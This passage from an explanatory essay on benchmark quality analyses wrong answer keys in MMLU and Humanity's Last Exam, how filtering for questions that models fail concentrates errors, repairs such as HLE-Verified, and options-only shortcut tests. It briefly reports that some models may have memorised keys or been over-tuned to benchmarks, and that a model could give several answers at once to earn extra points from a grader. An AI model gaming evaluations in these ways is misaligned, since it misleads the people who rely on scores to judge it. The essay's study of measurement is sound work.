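| The keys differed only in spacing or punctuation | 9 |
| The examiners had rewritten the options | 1 |
| The question depended on a case description printed elsewhere | 1 |
| The official keys really disagreed | 2 |

Two identical stems can need different answers if each originally came with its own figure, which is why missing figures were the most common cause.

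Checks for wrong answer keys need to compare the text of the answers, not their letters. If an exam board moves the right answer from B to D, each letter is correct for its own version of the question. For TMMLU+, an older set of Taiwanese exam questions, Huang and colleagues first compared letters and found 322 apparent conflicts, but only one remained when they compared the text.

Finding only two real conflicts in 31,312 groups is limited evidence that the keys are correct. If examiners had worked out each key afresh and got a share *e* of them wrong, the two keys for a repeated question would disagree about 2*e* of the time, so two conflicts would mean that only about 3 keys in 100,000 were wrong. More likely, examiners often reused the old key along with the old question. Any mistake in the old key would then appear in both years, and the comparison would not reveal it.

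The team left out 5,430 extracted questions that the exam authorities had voided. The comparison was also a poor guide to how many questions lacked a figure. It flagged 14 groups for this reason, but the team later reviewed all 148 subjects and withdrew a further 2,180 questions, most of which referred to missing figures. An earlier filter had removed 6,113 questions but missed these. Huang and colleagues point out that the questions a filter misses are harder to count than the ones it wrongly deletes, because nothing marks them.

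Comparing keys is more useful when they come from different sources, as with the annotators' and websites' answers in *URDUMMLU*, because each is then a more independent check on the other. Where they disagree, someone still has to decide which answer is right.

### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's items have wrong keys. A model matches the key on a share *a* of the sound items and a share *m* of the items with wrong keys. Sound items make up 1 − *e* of the test, so the model's expected score is

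(1 − *e*)*a* + *em*.

Subtracting this from *a* gives the number of points the wrong keys cost the model:

*e*(*a* − *m*).

Wrong keys lower a model's score most when the model usually picks the right answer and rarely matches a wrong key. They do not lower the score of a model that guesses at random, because it matches right and wrong keys equally often.

This example uses *e* = 0.065, close to the estimated share of MMLU questions with errors. It assumes that all of the errors are wrong keys, that each model is as likely to choose the right answer on these items as on other items, and that when it doesn't, it picks each of the other three options equally often. One of those three is the wrong key, so *m* = (1 − *a*)/3.

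| Accuracy on sound items (*a*) | Chance of matching a wrong key (*m*) | Expected score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 93.5% | 6.5 |
| 95% | 1.7% | 88.9% | 6.1 |
| 80% | 6.7% | 75.2% | 4.8 |
| 60% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 3.0 |
| 25% | 25% | 25.0% | 0 |

A perfect model would score 93.5%, so two strong models could both be near the limit while appearing to have room to improve. Wrong keys also narrow the differences between models' scores, so a true gap of 5 points shrinks to about 4.6.

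The effect on MMLU is smaller because only about 2% of its keys are wrong in the strict sense. With *e* = 0.0204, the model with 95% accuracy loses 1.9 points instead of 6.1. MMLU's other faults also lower the score, but by less per item. For example, a model that picks at random between two right answers will still match the key half the time.

The formula also helps explain a result from a real audit. In virology, where 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% overall and 93% on the sound questions. Solving for *m* gives about 30%, so on the faulty questions the model matched the key only slightly more often than random guessing would.

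### When rankings change

Under the assumptions in the table, the better of two models loses more points to wrong keys, but the expected order never changes. The order can reverse only if the weaker model matches wrong keys much more often than the stronger one. With *e* = 0.065, its advantage on the items with wrong keys must be more than 14.4 times (0.935/0.065) its deficit on the sound ones, so a one-point deficit would require an advantage of more than 14.4 points.

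Gema and colleagues compared model rankings in five of the worst-affected MMLU subjects, with and without the faulty questions. In professional law, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first both times. Other places changed a good deal. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B was 16th on all the questions and joint first on the sound ones. This change shows that the original virology ranking meant little, but the new one is not much better. The ten leading models originally scored between 55% and 60%, so small differences could move a model many places. The new ranking rests on only 43 questions. Four models tied for first with about 40 right, and a model with one fewer was fifth.

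Faulty questions cannot explain another of their examples. In human sexuality, an older version of GPT-4 fell from 91% on all the questions to 43% on the sound ones, and from fifth place to last. The annotators found faults in 17 of the 100 questions. A model that got 91 of the 100 right must have got at least 74 of the 83 sound ones right, or 89%. The two scores must therefore come from different sets of answers, or one of them is wrong.

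*Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised. Wrong keys may have had little to do with this. The researchers checked the first 100 questions, as graded on a public leaderboard, and found faults in about 30. Roughly 28 of these were grading problems, one was an ambiguous question and one was a wrong key. On GSM8K, models write a number instead of choosing an option, so the grading program has to recognise many ways of writing the same answer. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem, though the program must still find the chosen letter.

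In the clearest case of a model with a large advantage on wrong keys, Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to rate other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. If 6.5% of a benchmark's keys were wrong, a 40-point advantage on those items would hide a deficit of 2.8 points on the rest.

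Gema and colleagues also suspected memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. But by their own count, 20 of the 31 faulty questions in these subjects had more than one correct option, so a model could have matched the key by choosing a correct answer. A better test for memorisation would use only questions whose key is definitely wrong, because a model that is good at the subject is unlikely to choose a wrong answer that matches the key unless it has memorised it.

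## Choosing questions that models fail

When strong models all give answers that differ from the key, auditors take it as a sign that the key may be wrong. Some benchmark makers select for the same disagreement by testing each new question on current models and keeping it only if the models' answers don't match the key.

Benchmark developers choose questions that models fail because a test on which models score over 90% does little to show which model is better. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is correct and the key is wrong. If the writer of the gas item had mistakenly entered A as the key, every model that can do school physics would choose B, and the item would seem to be one that no model can solve.

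### How the filter concentrates wrong keys

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 5% of them have wrong keys. The models miss 10% of the sound questions and 95% of the wrongly keyed ones.

| | Submitted | Missed by the models and kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 950 | 95 |
| Wrong key | 50 | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 142.5 |

A third of the questions kept have wrong keys. In general, if a share *e* of the submissions have wrong keys, and the models miss a share *w* of those and a share *s* of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

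*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*s*).

The calculation is easier with odds. The odds that a submission has a wrong key are 1 to 19. The filter multiplies these odds by *w*/*s*, which is 9.5 here, giving odds of 1 to 2.

The next table changes only *s*, the share of sound questions that the models miss.

| Sound questions missed | Wrong keys among questions kept |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% |
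| 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 83% |

The filter does no harm while models miss almost every question, but it does more harm as they improve. Writers can raise *s* again by asking harder questions, but they are also more likely to make mistakes in those.

Keeping only the questions that several models all miss can raise the share of wrong keys further. Suppose 5% of questions have wrong keys, and a single model misses half of the sound questions and 95% of the wrongly keyed ones. Keeping the questions it misses raises the share of wrong keys to 9%. If five such models must all miss a question, and their mistakes are independent, only 3% of the sound questions remain but 77% of the wrongly keyed ones do, so wrong keys make up 57% of the set. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller.

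Reviewers can correct this only if they check the answers. To reduce the share of wrongly keyed questions from a third back to 5%, they would have to reject about nine in ten of them without rejecting any sound questions. They could start with the questions on which all the models gave the same answer.

### Building Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium report that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. About 41% of the questions are on mathematics. Only 24% are multiple choice, with five or more options, and the rest ask for a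 short exact answer.

Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question advanced if none of the models could answer it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Attempts tried on models | Over 70,000 |
| Missed by the models and sent to review | About 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review | About 6,000 |
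| Final public set | 2,500 |

About 19% of attempts produced a question that the models failed. If, for illustration, 5% of attempts had wrong keys and the models failed 95% of those, about 3,300 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 26%, would have had wrong keys. The attempts were not all separate questions, because contributors could change a question and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested changes such as using a different number of options.

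The rewards favoured questions that models failed. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. A wrong answer key could make models appear to fail a question, which gave its contributor an advantage over someone who had written a sound question of ordinary difficulty, at least until a reviewer noticed the error.

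Every submission had to include a detailed explanation of the answer. In the first review round, one to three people with graduate degrees in the subject scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose from the questions that had scored well.

These reviewers could see the explanations but did not have to check them fully. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says that the questions were too specialised for that, and the instructions excused reviewers from verifying an explanation if it would take more than five minutes. By comparison, each question kept in *Classroom Final Exam* received over two hours of review.

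Reviewers can reject a vague or trivial question in five minutes, and the two rounds of review removed most of the 13,000 questions. But if reviewers reject sound and wrongly keyed questions at the same rate, the share of wrong keys will be the same after review as it was after the filter.

The organisers knew about this weakness and, after the release, offered rewards to people who reported errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* launched with 3,000 questions, and the final public set has 2,500. The organisers also kept a private set to check whether models had been tuned to the public one.

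The low scores at launch, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, are weak evidence of how hard the questions were. The organisers acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design, because they had set out to remove questions that existing models could answer. They attribute the few correct answers to chance variation in a model's output between runs.

### Estimates of the error rate

There are several estimates of how many HLE questions have faulty answers. They cover different questions and count different things.

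| Source | Questions | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Samples from all subjects | Students at leading US universities solved the questions, and disputes went to the author and organisers | 15.4% expert disagreement |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Human experts and AI tools compared answers and explanations with published research | 29% (± 3.7 points) contradicted by the literature |
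| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Several experts reviewed each question | 18% expert disagreement |
| Organisers | The same questions | One dissenting expert was enough to flag a question | 25% |

The organisers reached the 15.4% estimate after two audits of 200 questions each. They used the first to find common faults, removed or revised other questions with similar problems, and then drew a new sample for the second. With only 200 questions, chance could move the estimate by about five points either way.

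FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published its audit in July 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

One question that FutureHouse criticised asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only about five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It blamed the incentives for questions like this, which seem designed to trick models.

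The 3.7-point margin that FutureHouse gives as a 95% confidence interval looks too narrow. A simple random sample would need nearly 580 questions for that precision, but HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry, including those with images. The margin could still be right if FutureHouse checked a large part of the set and adjusted its calculation for that.

The 29% and the 15.4% can both be true. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of HLE. If 29% of those questions are faulty and the overall rate is 15.4%, the rate for all other subjects is about 12%. FutureHouse's 29% does conflict with the organisers' estimate of 18%, because the two figures cover much the same subjects.

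### The organisers' replies

Phan and colleagues revised their preprint to respond to the FutureHouse audit. They write that an 18% disagreement rate is similar to the rates for other difficult benchmarks, and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics.

Frequent disagreement among physicians is a poor defence of HLE, because its rules required precise questions with unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. A question that competent physicians answer differently breaks those rules even when its key is defensible. The rate is also well above the 6.5% that Gema and colleagues estimated for faults of any kind in MMLU.

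Phan and colleagues also argue that an audit needs several experts per question, because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. They report that their own figure rises from 18% to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's method.

They are right that a lone reviewer can reject a good question. But flagging a question when any one of several experts objects is stricter than asking a single expert. Suppose three experts reviewed each question, at least two of them rejected 18% of the questions, and exactly one rejected another 7%. A single expert would then reject between 14% and 20% on average, depending on how often all three agreed. So the number of reviewers may explain less of the gap than the 25% suggests, and FutureHouse may have applied a stricter standard or caught errors that the organisers'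 experts missed.

Another reply is that some questions draw on contributors' own research experience, which is hard to find in the literature. This doesn't address FutureHouse's 29%, which refers to answers that published evidence directly contradicts, though it would be a good answer to an auditor who had rejected keys for lack of published support. If only the contributor has seen the evidence for a key, nobody else can check it, yet the organisers describe HLE's answers as easily verifiable.

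Phan and colleagues' most persuasive reply is that some of these multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that outside reviewers looked for proof as if the questions were open-ended. One disputed question asks which of several foods adult snakeflies "have been recorded" eating. The options are nectar, fungus, three foods with names from New Zealand, and two combinations. The key is nectar, and the explanation rules out the New Zealand foods because nobody has ever found a snakefly there.

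FutureHouse could not find any record of snakeflies eating nectar. The item asks about a matter of record, so without such a record none of the options is correct. It could still be defensible as a puzzle, because a test-taker might reach the key by elimination. The explanation also has a problem, because people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand around 1900, though they did not become established.

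The replies give good reasons not to treat every flagged question as wrong. But even the organisers' own lowest figure for the error rate, about one question in seven, is high enough to matter when comparing strong models.

### Repairing the questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 public HLE questions and tried to repair the faulty ones. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are tested on HLE.

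The work had two stages:

1. Outside experts judged the question, the key and the explanation separately. Several models tried each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. Experts on the team then weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged.
2. Two outside teams independently proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, and models offered further suggestions. Experts on the team chose or combined the repairs, keeping what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

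Zhai and colleagues labelled the remaining 689 questions "uncertain", a label they used when experts could not agree or when a decision needed unusual assumptions, an authoritative source or knowledge that the team lacked. They limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answers. Among the questions not accepted in the first stage, experts marked roughly three-quarters of the explanations in engineering and the humanities as uncertain and almost none as definitely wrong.

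A question marked "revised" did not necessarily have a wrong key, because some revisions changed only the explanation. Explanations were the weakest part. Of the mathematics questions that the first stage did not accept, 36.8% had an invalid key and 65.9% had an invalid explanation. For biology and medicine, the figures were 38.2% and 66.4%. Contributors had to explain their answers, and they wrote thousands of explanations, many of them wrong. Reviewers were told that they did not have to work through the long ones.

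Zhai and colleagues compared models' scores before and after the repairs, both on the full set and on the items whose question or key had changed. The second group excludes items where only the explanation changed, because such changes do not affect scores. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models they tested. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected |
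|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Accuracy on the changed items rose by 30 to 40 points. These gains give a rough estimate of how many items changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed items and 9.95 on the full set, so if its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed items make up about 26% of the set. The figures for the other models imply between 24% and 29%. Some changes only fixed notation, especially in computer science, so fewer items than this had wrong keys.

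The corrected items were also easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% of the other questions. A filter that keeps the questions that models miss should have this effect, because a question of ordinary difficulty can pass only if something is wrong with it.

Models may instead score better on the corrected items because their answers influenced the corrections. Experts saw models' answers before deciding whether a key was wrong and what should replace it, so some keys may have shifted towards answers that models tend to give. Models would then score better even where the original key was right. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers as supporting evidence and left the decisions to people, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. To measure this risk, experts who had not seen any model's answer could solve a sample of the corrected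 items.

Some corrections need no such test. The original answer to one mathematics question was a general formula that gave wrong results when the reviewers worked through small cases. Other corrections are more debatable, such as one to a question about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the main model accepts or rejects piece by piece. The question asks how often the main model should accept the drafts if the same model does both jobs.

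The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips round slightly differently in the two jobs. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1, which is the right answer in theory. An engineer who ran the check might well see a rate slightly below 1, just as an engineer with a pressure gauge could defend option D in the gas item. This partly supports the organisers' point about research experience. Adding a few words to the question telling the reader to ignore rounding would have been safer.

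The faults also made models look more overconfident than they were. Models tested on HLE report how confident they are in each answer, and calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and their accuracy. The repairs cut GPT-5.2's calibration error from 63 to 28 on the changed items and from 45 to 36 on the full set. Part of its apparent overconfidence was therefore confidence in answers that the repaired benchmark accepts.

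Even the 668 questions accepted unchanged may contain a few bad keys. *Theoria* (2026) used a sample of them to test a method that certifies a model's answer only if the reasoning behind it passes a check. Of 105 certified answers, 96 strictly matched the key, and all 105 were accepted under a more lenient count. Someone would have to read the nine mismatches to tell whether they come from the method, the strict matching or the keys.

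### Scores near the noise ceiling

Models have improved a lot since HLE came out. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. At that level, the error rate of the answer key strongly affects what the score means.

The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would get on a test with faulty keys. It is a little higher than the share of sound questions, because a model can sometimes match a bad key. On the items that Zhai and colleagues changed, models matched the original version's key 8% to 20% of the time. The table uses a match rate of 10% for every model and applies three possible error rates to a score of 74.2%.

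| Questions with wrong keys | Noise ceiling | Accuracy on sound questions implied by a score of 74.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5% | 78% |
| 15.4% | 86.1% | 86% |
| 26% | 76.6% | 97% |

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 still misses more than a fifth of the correctly keyed questions. If 26% are wrong, it already gets nearly all the correctly keyed questions right, and a later model that scores 76% would be close to perfect.

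The score also puts an upper limit on the share of keys that are wrong. A model that matches 10% of wrong keys cannot reach 74.2% if more than about 29% of all keys are wrong. The limit would be higher if the model had memorised HLE's published answers or had found the same mistaken sources as the question writers.

FutureHouse found a likely example of a shared source in a pharmacy question that asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The key is one hour, but FutureHouse reads the official US standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. It traced the confusion to a California pharmacy board meeting slide, which AI search tools often find and repeat. A model that searches the web could therefore score higher on this question by copying the error than by reading the standard correctly.

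Such points can decide which model ranks first when scores are near the maximum, so a lead of a point or two would be poor evidence of greater knowledge. The private set could reveal memorised answers, but it would not solve this problem if its questions went through the same filter and brief review.

Phan and colleagues foresaw that models would reach the ceiling. In their preprint, they promise HLE-Rolling, a version that the organisers would update with corrections and new questions, for researchers to use once scores on the original stopped being informative. Regular corrections would raise the ceiling, but scores from different dates would be directly comparable only if each came with a version number. New questions would bring back the original problem if the organisers chose them by testing even stronger models.

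A newer version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, replaced HLE with it in October, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, 2026). According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Models answer each question once, without tools, and another model grades the answers. The 68% is therefore not comparable with Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the full test.

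Artificial Analysis calls HLE-Diamond a "refined" version of HLE. This could mean that experts removed wrong keys, which would raise the highest score a perfect model could get, that the makers kept the hardest questions, which would lower it, or both. Suppose 15% of HLE's keys are wrong, and someone keeps only the questions missed by a model that fails 25% of the correctly keyed questions and 90% of the wrongly keyed ones. Wrong keys would then make up 39% of the new set, and a perfect model that matched a tenth of them would score only about 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, so selection this harmful is unlikely, but that score is still compatible with up to about 36% of the keys being wrong. An independent check of 200 randomly chosen questions, by experts who answer before they see the key, would narrow that range far more than another model's score.

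## Whether a right answer shows the intended ability

Even if every answer key in a benchmark is correct, a model can choose the right answer without using the tested ability, or have the ability and still choose a wrong one. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability that a benchmark aims to measure. The "construct" is that ability, such as mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly.

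One science item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The keyed answer is a car engine, and the distractors are a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only the four options. The model's stated reason for choosing the engine was that everything else belongs in a kitchen. This reasoning involves no chemistry, so the model reached the right answer without using the knowledge the item was meant to test.

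Models can also fail for an unintended reason. A question in MMLU-Pro asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but a language model added "does not change" as a distractor. Balepur and colleagues found in their *BenchMarker* audit that models split between these two options, so a model that works out the physics correctly may still be marked wrong. Strict output formats can have the same effect. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a format such as JSON, which some models have difficulty producing.

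These errors change a score in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. If a model gets 10 items out of 100 right only by spotting the odd option out, and 10 others wrong only because of formatting, its total is the same as if every item had measured the intended ability, even though a fifth of them did not.

### Hiding the question

A simple way to check whether items can be answered without the intended ability is to hide the question and show only the options. If the options contain no clues to the answer, accuracy should be close to chance.

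Researchers developed this kind of test on sentence pairs. To build SNLI, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone. It chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

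The classifier succeeded because the workers relied on habits. To contradict a sentence, they often used words like "nobody" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write something that might be true, they tended to add an adjective or a purpose, which made the sentence longer. To write something definitely true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their worked example used "animals outdoors" for the true sentence and "to catch a stick" for the possible one.

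Models given both sentences seemed to benefit from these habits. The best of three such models scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on the pairs it got wrong. Some of that gap may arise because pairs without obvious clues are also harder in other ways.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) applied the test to language models by giving four open models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than a baseline that always chose the most common letter. The largest margin was 33 points, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a model wrote the distractors, so Llama 2 may have identified the right answers by a difference in style.

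The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the answers. In one check, they repeated the correct answer to a question under all four letters, so only a model that remembered the letter could beat the baseline. The models hardly ever beat the baseline in this check or in two similar ones.

The next table gives more recent results. The GPT-5 figure comes from the 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues. The trained classifier is from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), and the GPT-5.6 figures are from *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026).

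| Benchmark | What answered from the options alone | Nominal guessing floor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | GPT-5 | 25% | 55.7% |
| MMLU | Trained classifier | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Trained classifier | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Trained classifier | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Trained classifier | 50% | 83% |
| Ukrainian judges' exam, filtered | GPT-5.6 | 25% | 51.5% |
| LEXam, Swiss law exams | GPT-5.6 | 25% | 22.8% |

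The classifier's scores mean something different from the others because Chandak and colleagues trained it, a small model called Qwen3-4B, on the options from part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy shows how much right and wrong options differ, but models without this training may not exploit those differences. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro.

The classifier did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro has up to ten options instead of four. A classifier that could discard all six added distractors would again choose among four options, so it should score close to its 39% on MMLU. The questions also changed between the two benchmarks, but the result suggests that the model-written distractors were easy to tell apart from the other options.

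### Filtering out items that models can guess

An obvious fix is to delete every item that a model can answer without the question. Ovcharov tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the options for each item, eight times in random orders, and chose the key 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, whereas random guessing would be unlikely to achieve this on even one.

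Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku answered correctly at least five times, and a small number with too few readable answers. On the 8,128 items left, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. The filter had removed the clues that Haiku could use but left many that stronger models could use.

A model can score above 25% without finding clues. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered items, but it chose A 92% of the time, and A was the key more often than any other letter. Its preference for A alone would have given it 28.7%. GPT-5.6's choice of letters alone would have given it only 25.0%, so the other 26.5 points of its score came from the content of the options.

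The exam has been public since July 2024, so models could have seen it in training. To check, Ovcharov hid one of an item's distractors and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the distractor almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure. However, it did no better on those items than on others when choosing the key without seeing the question.

GPT-5.6 did no better than chance on LEXam when it saw only the answer options. Those options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to numbered statements in the question and mean nothing without them. Ovcharov concludes that this format prevents models from answering without the question. That may be too generous, because hiding the question also hides the statements. A model that can recognise true statements of law might still answer some items without reading the rest of the question. Showing the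 model only the statements and the options would be a fairer comparison.

Options-only accuracy also doesn't measure how many of a model's correct answers fail to show the intended ability. On a sample of 400 filtered items, GPT-5.6 chose the key 95.8% of the time with the question and 52.4% without it, so on at least 43% of the items it chose the key only when it could see the question. It may also have used the question properly on items it could have answered from the options alone.

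### Guessing the question from the options

A model that chooses the key from the options alone may have worked out what the question was. The *BenchMarker* paper gives the example of an item whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it could notice that the other three are difficult to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can. The second method uses knowledge the item was meant to test.

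Some evidence suggests that models do this. Balepur and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 write a question to fit the options and then answer it. In 43 cases where the question was answerable and the model's answer matched the key, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original. The 2025 study examined the reasoning that newer models wrote before answering. On ARC, when this reasoning included a guess at the hidden question, the guess matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures.

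The *BenchMarker* audit therefore counted an item as having a shortcut only if models chose the key and guessed a different question. This cut the share of TruthfulQA items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

These matches are weaker evidence than they appear. A question written to fit a wrong option can hardly match the original, so matches were bound to be rare when the model answered wrongly. A model that picked the correct option because of its style, and then wrote a question to fit it, would also often come close to the original. Balepur and colleagues checked that the models' written reasoning was consistent with their answers and mentioned clues the researchers had planted, but they treat the reasoning only as soft evidence of how the models chose.

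Changing the items would help separate the two explanations. The researchers replaced the car engine in the exothermic reaction item with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen. Gemini then chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. If it had inferred a question about producing heat, it should have chosen the stove. This demonstration is convincing, but it covers only one item.

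A larger experiment could have one person rewrite every option in the same style and at the same length without changing its meaning. If options-only accuracy fell to chance, the models had probably been relying on writing habits, whereas if it stayed high, they were more likely to be using the options' meaning.

Testing people, which Ovcharov did not do, would also help. One item in the Ukrainian exam asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The key is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". A lawyer who knows the civil code could recognise the right phrase without seeing the question. If lawyers scored above chance on such items and other people did not, success from the options alone would partly reflect legal knowledge.

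Benchmark makers can also give several questions the same options, with each option correct for exactly one question. With four questions and four options, a model that cannot see the questions has no reason to answer them differently, so it will average 25% however it guesses. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) uses a related method, in which a group of questions shares one pool of options. On the same MMLU-Pro items, Gemma 4 26B's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 51.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 89.8% to 88.6%. Some of the drop may come from pooled options that are also right answers. The researchers had three models look for such options and flagged a question if two of them found one.

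Models may not use shortcuts when they can see the question. In the *BenchMarker* audit, ten models averaged 73% accuracy on items with shortcuts and 77% on items without them. If the shortcuts had been adding many points, accuracy should have been higher on the items that had them. Removing those items also did not change the models' ranking. The comparison is imperfect because a model judged whether the guessed questions matched the originals, and its chance-corrected agreement with people was only 0.61.

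### Multiple choice against free answers

Removing the options prevents test-takers from using them to work out the answer. In the gas item, someone who knows only that heating a sealed, rigid container raises the pressure can reject the options in which the pressure falls or stays the same. They can also reject an increase to nearly five times the starting pressure, which seems far too large for 100 degrees of warming, so only the correct answer remains. Without the options, the same person would have to calculate the factor of 1.33.

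Free answers are hard to mark because people and models can express the same answer in many ways. Chandak and colleagues used a method they call answer matching, in which one model answers the question without seeing the options and a second model compares that answer with the key. The second model only has to recognise whether the two answers mean the same thing, not solve the problem itself.

They tested this on the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can check free answers reliably. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 52% correctly. Answer matching agreed almost perfectly with the program, even when the grader was a very small model (chance-corrected coefficient of 0.97). Multiple-choice results for the same problems had a coefficient of only 0.26. In 85% of the mismatches, the model answered correctly in multiple choice but not in free response.

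Lucky guesses explain only part of this. If the model had chosen the correct option on every problem it could solve and guessed among four options on the rest, the coefficient would have been about 0.75. The options must have helped or misled it in other ways, or its answers must have varied between attempts.

For questions with answers in words, Chandak and colleagues asked people to grade models' responses. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20%, and the best models tested scored about 60%. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably in the rankings when models had to answer freely, while some small commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the changes are useful mainly as evidence that a model's rank can depend on the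 question format.

Many multiple-choice questions do not work without their options. "Which of the following is an example of erosion?" has countless correct answers, so a grader with one key would reject most of them. When the researchers kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single answer, they lost more than half, and the remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics, so a comparison based on them may not hold for history or law. Using free answers also does not correct wrong keys, and a model might earn extra points by giving several answers at once, which the researchers did not test.

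Whether multiple-choice or free-response questions are better depends on what the score is supposed to show. People rarely give a chatbot four possible answers, so free responses are better evidence of how well it will answer users' questions. Multiple choice is a reasonable test for a system that will choose from a fixed list, such as one that assigns patients to hospital departments.

### How often benchmark makers argue for validity

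Benchmark makers need to decide what they want to measure before they can choose a suitable format. Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers explain that decision. They filtered 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, first by keyword, then with a language model, and then by hand. Twenty-nine experts coded the remaining 445 benchmarks.

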